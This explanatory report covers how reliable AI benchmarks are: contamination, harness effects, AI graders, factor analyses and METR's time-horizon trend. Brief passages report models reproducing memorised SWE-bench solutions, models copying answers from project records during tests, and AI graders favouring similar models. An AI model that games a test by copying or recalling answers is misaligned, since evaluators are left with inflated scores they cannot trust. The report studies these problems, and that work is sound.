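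To check whether models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training, OpenAI had one model question three others from different companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 exchanges per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when the prompt gave little more than the problem's ID.

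GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning gave, from memory, the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the benchmark's best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that the model had memorised all 31, so memorisation may have inflated its score by less than 6.2 points.

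Benchmarks with no items in common can still share contamination if they draw on the same public source. A model that learned from a project's code and release notes has an advantage on any test built from that project. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but models can also look up answers during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

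### Formats and harnesses

Multiple-choice questions raise scores because a model can guess. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, with 2 to 19 answer options. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 70% with two options and 43% with 19. Guessing helps weaker models more, which makes the differences between models look smaller. Requiring answers in a structured computer format lowers scores, because a model can get the format wrong even when it knows the answer. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required this for some answers.

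The *harness* is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory during a test and collects its answers. It can change a score by more than the difference between two generations of models, as results on ARC-AGI-3 showed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the benchmark tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

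| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the scores is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. A researcher with only the first column would conclude that GPT-6 Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, but the second column suggests that the amount of reasoning hardly matters.

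OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

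TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra used the Provider Adapter harness for that score, while GPT-5.6 Sol used the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra's two scores can both be correct because they measure different quantities. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Readers can't tell which quantity a score estimates unless the harness is reported with it. If two benchmarks both use a harness that discards a model's reasoning, their scores may agree but be far below what the model would achieve in ordinary use.

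### When another AI model does the grading

Software can check a number or a letter against an answer key, but longer answers need judgement. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used a language model to grade at least some items. A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in which two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Wrong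 answers matched more often when the two models came from the same company, and also when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose the grader gets 80% of the questions right and a weaker model gets 60%. They are both right on 57%, and both wrong on 17%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the grader accepts

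57% + (0.6 × 17%) = 67%

of the weaker model's answers, 7 points too many. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would be both right on only 48% and both wrong on 8%. With a one-in-three chance of matching when both are wrong, the grader would accept about 51%, which is 9 points too few. So correlated errors can turn an unfairly harsh grader into an unfairly lenient one.

A stronger model that answers 90% of the questions correctly would get a score below its true accuracy. If the model and the grader are both right on 79% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, the grader accepts 79% + (0.6 × 9%), or about 84%, of the model's answers. The gap between the weaker and stronger models shrinks from 30 points to 17.

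Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. The problem is that two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would still be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. An earlier measure, error consistency, therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

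(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, the result would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

They then put 8,707 questions to models in two formats, multiple choice with an answer key and free text with an AI grader. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and a smaller model from the Qwen2.5-72B family scored 41%. The ranking reversed when Qwen2.5-72B graded the free-text answers, marking 67% of Llama's correct and 71% of the smaller model's. All nine graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after the analysis allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable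 ones also made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

Part of that trend could come from the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the analysis will count this as a matching error. Wrong keys make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer. That wouldn't explain why graders favour similar models after adjusting for accuracy, though, and it doesn't make a panel of AI graders independent. Like the ten scales calibrated with one weight, ten graders whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would be worth fewer than three independent ones. (The 60% match on Helm is not a correlation of this kind.)

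### Separating an ability from the way it is tested

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out whether a correlation between tests comes from what the tests measure or how they measure it. Their *multitrait-multimethod matrix* is a table of correlations for at least two abilities ("traits"), each tested by at least two methods. Tests of the same ability should correlate well even if their methods differ (*convergent validity*). These correlations should also be higher than those between tests of different abilities, including tests that use the same method (*discriminant validity*).

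Suppose a large group of models takes four tests, a multiple-choice test and a written test in both maths and history. In this invented example, 30% of the variance in each test's scores comes from ability in the subject, 50% from skill with the format and 20% from errors specific to that test. Maths ability and history ability correlate at 0.4. The two format skills are unrelated to each other and to the abilities.

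Two maths tests in different formats have only the ability in common, so their correlation is 0.30. A maths test and a history test in the same format share the format skill, and their abilities are partly related, so their correlation is 0.50 + (0.4 × 0.30) = 0.62. If the format differs as well, only the 0.12 from related abilities remains. The full matrix is:

| | Maths, choice | Maths, written | History, choice | History, written |
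|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, choice | 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Maths, written | 0.30 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| History, choice | 0.62 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.30 |
| History, written | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 1 |

The shared format accounts for 0.50 of the 0.62 correlation between the two multiple-choice tests. A researcher who ran only those tests might mistakenly conclude that maths and history depend largely on one ability. Adding the written tests reveals the problem, because the two maths tests correlate much less with each other than each does with the history test in the same format. If ability contributed 70% of the variance and format only 10%, the three correlations would be 0.70, 0.38 and 0.28, and the tests would meet both of Campbell and Fiske's conditions.

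The same table works if the two "methods" are harnesses, graders or sources of items. But it requires testing every ability with every method, and published AI scores rarely cover all the combinations.

### One factor behind many benchmarks?

Researchers more often collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and apply *factor analysis*, a method for explaining the correlations between scores with a few hidden variables, called factors. The simplest version treats each score as a fixed multiple of one factor plus an error specific to that benchmark. If the factor explains most of the variance, a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on the rest well.

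Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the method to 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and looked for a general factor like the one psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict the performance of future models. The most recent analyses are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Apart from Burnell and colleagues, all of them found one dominant factor or component:

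| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The 80% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable with the other two because they come from principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate out each benchmark's own errors. The 90% figure is based on only 19 models. The pattern also appears in Danish, where *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explains 75% of the variance across eight tests.

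Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. But the factors were correlated with each other, and the factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as one would expect with so few AI models. The language-modelling factor was also strongest for tests scored by how well an AI model predicts the next word, so it may partly reflect that scoring method.

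A dominant factor has several possible explanations, including one in which the benchmarks have no ability in common. If ten benchmarks tested unrelated abilities, but 75% of the variance in every score came from skill with a format they all used, each pair would have a correlation of 0.75, and factor analysis would find a single factor explaining 75% of the variance. The figure for the 156 models is also 75%. The hypothetical case is extreme, but factor analysis alone can't rule it out.

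The best evidence for a real general ability comes from Ruan and colleagues. They used components from seven benchmarks to predict performance on more complex tasks outside that set, and their predictions were more accurate than those based on the models' size or the computing power used to train them. So the components contain information that isn't specific to those benchmarks and isn't captured by size.

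Kearns thinks the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. In his analysis of 4,395 models, letting size influence the hidden abilities directly improved the fit and made the dominant factor disappear. Other results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Burnell and colleagues' largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, so size accounted for about half of the factor's variance. Size accounted for a quarter of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

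Larger models may be better at almost everything, so size and general ability are compatible explanations. But because size affects scores, the correlations depend on which models the researcher includes. As with the twenty objects weighed and pushed, a wide range of true values makes two estimates correlate strongly. Suppose differences in size contribute a variance of 100 to the scores on both a maths and a history benchmark, and everything else contributes an unrelated 25 to each. The correlation is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. Among models of similar size, the 100 might fall to 5, which would make the correlation 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17. Both benchmarks would separate large models from small ones, but the ranking of the best models on one would do little to predict their ranking on the other.

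The samples have other problems. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. Many public models are also slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac reduced a list of 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove such copies.

Shared training data could produce a general factor too. Developers train most models on similar text from the internet, and a larger sample of it contains more of every subject. Knowledge of history and chemistry would then rise together even if neither depended on a common skill. Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's subtitle whether their results indicate general intelligence or "achievement", meaning acquired knowledge.

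Finally, benchmarks can correlate because they share a method. All 19 of the puzzle sets that Kearns analysed were multiple-choice, and one harness ran them all and took each model's most probable letter as its answer. His results are good evidence that size matters, but they can't show how much of the remaining correlation comes from ability and how much from the method. Scale and shared training probably explain a large part of the dominant factor, while shared method could contribute anywhere from slightly to substantially. Measuring its contribution would take a design like Campbell and Fiske's.

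Benchmark designers could supply some of the missing evidence, but many don't. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for a similar ability. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or reported uncertainties when comparing models. Nearly half of the definitions given described contested concepts, such as harmlessness, which makes it hard to say whether two benchmarks have the same target. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests that AI companies develop themselves. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, but the shortfalls are so large that this is unlikely to change the overall picture.

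### Comparing separate item sets

Anyone with access to the models can make a more direct check by testing one ability with two sets of items that differ in source, format and grader. They would estimate each model's ability from each set separately, then compare the estimates.

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two models, A and B, is better at fixing software bugs. The first set has 400 problems from public projects, graded by automatic tests. The second has 300 problems that engineers wrote privately for the purpose. Other engineers grade the solutions without knowing which model produced them. The invented results are:

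| | Model A | Model B | A's advantage in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public problems, automatic tests | 80% | 70% | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| Private problems, human graders | 52% | 55% | −0.12 ± 0.16 |

The last column compares the models within each set, since the private problems are harder and 80% can't be compared directly with 52%. It uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, because a gain of 10 points means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. For the public problems, A's advantage is ln(80/20) − ln(70/30), or 0.54.

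The two estimates of A's advantage differ by 0.66, with a combined standard error of 0.23. If the true advantage were the same in both cases, chance would produce a difference this large, 2.8 standard errors, about once in 200 cases. The standard errors are probably a little too large, because both models answer the same items and tend to miss the same ones. An overall average would have put A ahead without showing that the two estimates disagree.

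As with two instruments, the disagreement alone does not show which set is at fault. Model A may have seen the public problems in training, the automatic tests may reject some of B's correct solutions, or the human graders may favor B's style. The tester can distinguish these explanations by changing one feature at a time. If engineers regrade the solutions to the public problems and A's lead stays the same, the automatic tests are not the reason for it. If A's lead disappears on newly written problems graded by the same automatic tests, contamination becomes the most likely explanation.

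The two sets may also measure different skills. Bugs from mature public projects may require a model to read more code than bugs invented for a test, and A may be better at that. The tester should therefore write down in advance which skill both sets are supposed to measure and have someone check the items against that description.

If the two sets agree, the tester should check what they still have in common. In this example, both would normally run in the same harness. Rerunning a sample of the items in a second harness would show whether a shared harness like the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 is lowering both scores.

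## Have the measured trends in AI capability been independently confirmed?

Most benchmarks become too easy for the best models within a few years, so they can't track the growth of capability for longer than that. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to solve this by measuring a model's *time horizon*. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined this as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

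More recent accounts usually give a doubling time of about four months. Several organisations have published similar figures, but most of them used METR's data, so the estimate is less well confirmed than it looks.

### Two fits to one set of tasks

METR fits two curves to get its trend. The first gives each model a horizon. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a *human time*, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. These range from a second to more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits this curve:

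probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. The probability is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, and 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

For the second fit, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first fit does not use release dates, so METR's method does not build exponential growth into the horizons.

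Every point on METR's trend line depends on the same tasks and the same estimates of how long humans take to do them. If METR had overstated every time by a factor of two, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be correct, because a constant factor raises the line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose the horizon seems to rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is a doubling every four months. If the times for the long tasks are twice the true values and the others are right, the horizon really rose to four hours, a doubling every six months, yet the points could still lie close to a straight line.

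Human completion times are least certain for long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. According to a later analysis by METR (2026), about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this noise would shorten the latest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

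A model's repeated attempts at a task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model would get the same result every time in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%.

METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, which changed the doubling times:

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
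|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two lines in the first row match partly because METR did not retest the three earliest models, so both lines use the same old values for them. The other rows are not separate measurements either, because the longer periods include the models released since 2024.

The difference between 165 and 131 days would be unremarkable if the two suites had no tasks in common, at about 1.4 combined standard errors. But 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them revised, so the results should have been closer. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

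In March METR corrected a mistake that had made the curves in the first fit too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose details are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop came from a handful of research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

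The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In a 2026 METR post, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Where the four-month figure comes from

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at "roughly every four months". The figure appears under the heading "Evidence from the outside world", and a footnote refers to METR's measure. Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated the figure, but it gives three examples. One of its models managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, another managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and a third managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. In these examples, the horizon doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months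 in the second.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a more exact doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. AISI calculated this from METR's 80% horizons for models since late 2024. Adding Claude Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time to 4.0 months.

News reports make it harder to trace the source of the 4.2-month figure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes it to METR, although AISI calculated it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but it showed one every seven months.

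Other researchers have reused METR's data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits new lines to METR's time horizons to project when AI systems will handle tasks that take a person a week, a month or a year. Its error bands reflect the variation among the chosen models but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) looks for a different pattern in how the success rates METR measured fall as tasks get longer. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress, including the AI Futures Project's, often depend on the same data.

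All these figures depend on METR's times for long tasks, so they would all be wrong if those times were wrong. Their agreement shows that different analysts get similar results from the same measurements. This helps guard against analysts' mistakes, but it doesn't independently confirm the measurements.

### Three analyses of the same training runs

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between making a language model larger and training it on more text. They trained more than 400 models and analysed the results in three ways. They expected the best model size to grow as a power of the computing budget, and the three analyses gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

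For the compute budget of an earlier DeepMind model, the three measurements implied best sizes of 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters, so they agree less well than they appear to. Hoffmann and colleagues then built a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, and their study became known as the Chinchilla paper.

In the 2024 paper *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined DeepMind's third analysis. They reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula did not fit it. The stated uncertainties were also far too small, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The cause was a fitting program that stopped before reaching the best fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit properly, the exponent was about 0.51, in line with the other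 two analyses.

That comparison exposed a fault in one analysis, but it couldn't test the training runs, because all the analyses used the same ones. There was some reason to doubt those runs, since Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found an exponent of 0.73 from different runs in 2020.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues used new training runs to investigate why OpenAI's result differed from DeepMind's Chinchilla result. They reproduced OpenAI's result, then changed one part of the method at a time. Three details explained the difference: how to count the computation in the model's last layer, how long to spend gradually increasing the learning rate at the start, and how to tune the training settings for models of different sizes. After they corrected all three, their runs agreed closely with the Chinchilla result. This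 was much stronger confirmation than the original three analyses, because an error in DeepMind's runs could not have affected Porian's.

Nguyen and Fithian's study of the time horizon is a re-analysis like that of Besiroglu and colleagues. METR assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI models as the logarithm of the time people need for them increases. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

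METR's January table gives time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025. Much of that rise falls in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results looked almost identical to METR's horizons. That makes a large error in METR's curve fitting less likely, but both calculations use the same test results.

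### A separate set of cyber tasks

AISI also has its own suite of tasks, which tests whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert. In February 2026 it calculated that the 80% horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With any one model left out, the doubling time was between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

METR's 80% horizons over roughly the same period give a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI's result is the best independent support for METR's trend because it comes from AISI's own tests and timings. A few mistimed software tasks in METR's suite, or unusually good scores on some of its tasks, would not affect AISI's result.

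Still, the two estimates share more than the models they test. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, and both organisations mostly rely on estimates of how long their longest tasks take people. If experts tend to overestimate these times, both trends will look too steep. Both organisations also use Inspect, testing software that AISI developed and METR adopted in January 2026. This is probably a minor problem, since METR got very similar horizons when it ran three models on its new suite with both Inspect and its own software.

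The agreement is also less stable than it looks because it depends on which periods are compared. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time, 8 months, could be matched with METR's 6.5 months since 2019, and its February estimate of 4.7 months with METR's 4.3 months since 2023. But METR's figure since 2024 is 2.9 months. With several periods to choose from, it is easy to find one that agrees. The comparison between 4.7 and 4.2 months avoids most of this problem because both estimates use similar starting dates and the same success rate.

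Since February, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have done much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether the results reflect a faster trend or a one-off jump. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

AISI limits how much text a model can process per task. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR's measurements become unreliable at about the same point, so we can't use either suite to establish whether progress has recently sped up.

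### Time as a measure of difficulty in other fields

METR extended its method to other kinds of task in 2025 and found similar exponential trends, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The comparison is useful because it covers different tasks, but METR used the same method, so the results depend on the same assumption that the time a task takes a human is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI model.

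The time a task takes humans doesn't always predict how well AI does on it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. In 2026 Mertens and colleagues also found a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On METR's software tasks the link is strong overall, but AI success rates are roughly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

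A doubling time is almost meaningless if the link between task length and success is weak, which corresponds to a small β in METR's formula. Suppose a new model succeeds on 55% of tasks of a certain length and its predecessor succeeded on 45%. The 50% horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 if β is 1, but by a factor of about 55 if β is 0.1. With the smaller β, a modest gain would look like very fast doubling.

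Exponential growth in several fields supports the view that models are improving broadly. But similar doubling times in two fields confirm each other only if the time a task takes humans predicts model success about equally well in both.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score without using human time. Its statistical model assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark. An AI model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the difficulty, and more when its ability is greater. The benchmarks also differ in how sharply their scores rise with ability.

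When some AI models are tested on more than one benchmark, their scores can be used to compare other models that have no benchmark in common. In an invented example, model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73%. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%. If both benchmarks are equally sensitive to ability, B's 73% places it one unit above A in ability, and its 27% places it one unit below C. C is therefore two units above A.

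An error in one score can spread through the same connections. If B scored higher on the easy benchmark only because it had seen some of the questions in training, and would otherwise have scored 50%, then B should be level with A, and C should be only one unit above A. Scores from more AI models on both benchmarks would make such an error easier to detect, because they could be inconsistent with B's.

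About 85% of METR's tasks are private, so few are likely to appear in the benchmarks Epoch uses. Errors in METR's tasks and timings are therefore unlikely to affect the index much. The index cannot confirm a doubling time, though, because its units are arbitrary. A steady rise in the index could correspond to a steady doubling of the time horizon, but someone would have to work out how many index points equal one doubling. Using METR's horizons to do that would make the result depend on METR. The index can still test whether progress sped up, and when.

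METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in a recent investigation of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The acceleration in Anthropic's index is different from the one in METR's time horizons. METR's doubling time had already fallen from 196 days to 89 for models released since 2024, and almost all of those models came out before the end of 2025. Anthropic's index shows the increase after October 2025, and in METR's comparison, March 2024 to October 2025 is the slower period. Progress could have sped up twice, but neither result confirms the other.

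Outsiders also cannot check much of the more recent result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that including newer models that Anthropic has not released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

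### Tasks that software can't score

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. The same concern applies to METR's time horizons, since the 228 tasks in its suite have clear goals and are scored by software. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks, so it could make both measures rise faster than models improve at work with less obvious goals. Even another research group using different questions and timings would not expose such a gap if it also chose tasks that software could score.

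METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI models, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

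Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show much less capability on real work. He says OpenAI's time horizon on its own research tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The comparison is valuable because the tasks come from ordinary work. But four months is a short period, and as models improve, staff may give them harder or vaguer tasks that would have taken a person the same amount of time, which could hide some of the progress.

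If both sets of results are right, METR's original tasks and OpenAI's internal ones measure different quantities. The horizon on well-defined, automatically scored tasks has grown very quickly, and AISI's cyber results support this, though they can't establish the exact rate. Neither the horizon trend nor AISI's results show how fast models are improving at choosing a research question or judging an argument. METR's new tests could show this, but one round of results shows only how good the models are now. To measure a trend, METR would have to give the same tasks to later models, and to earlier ones while they are still available.
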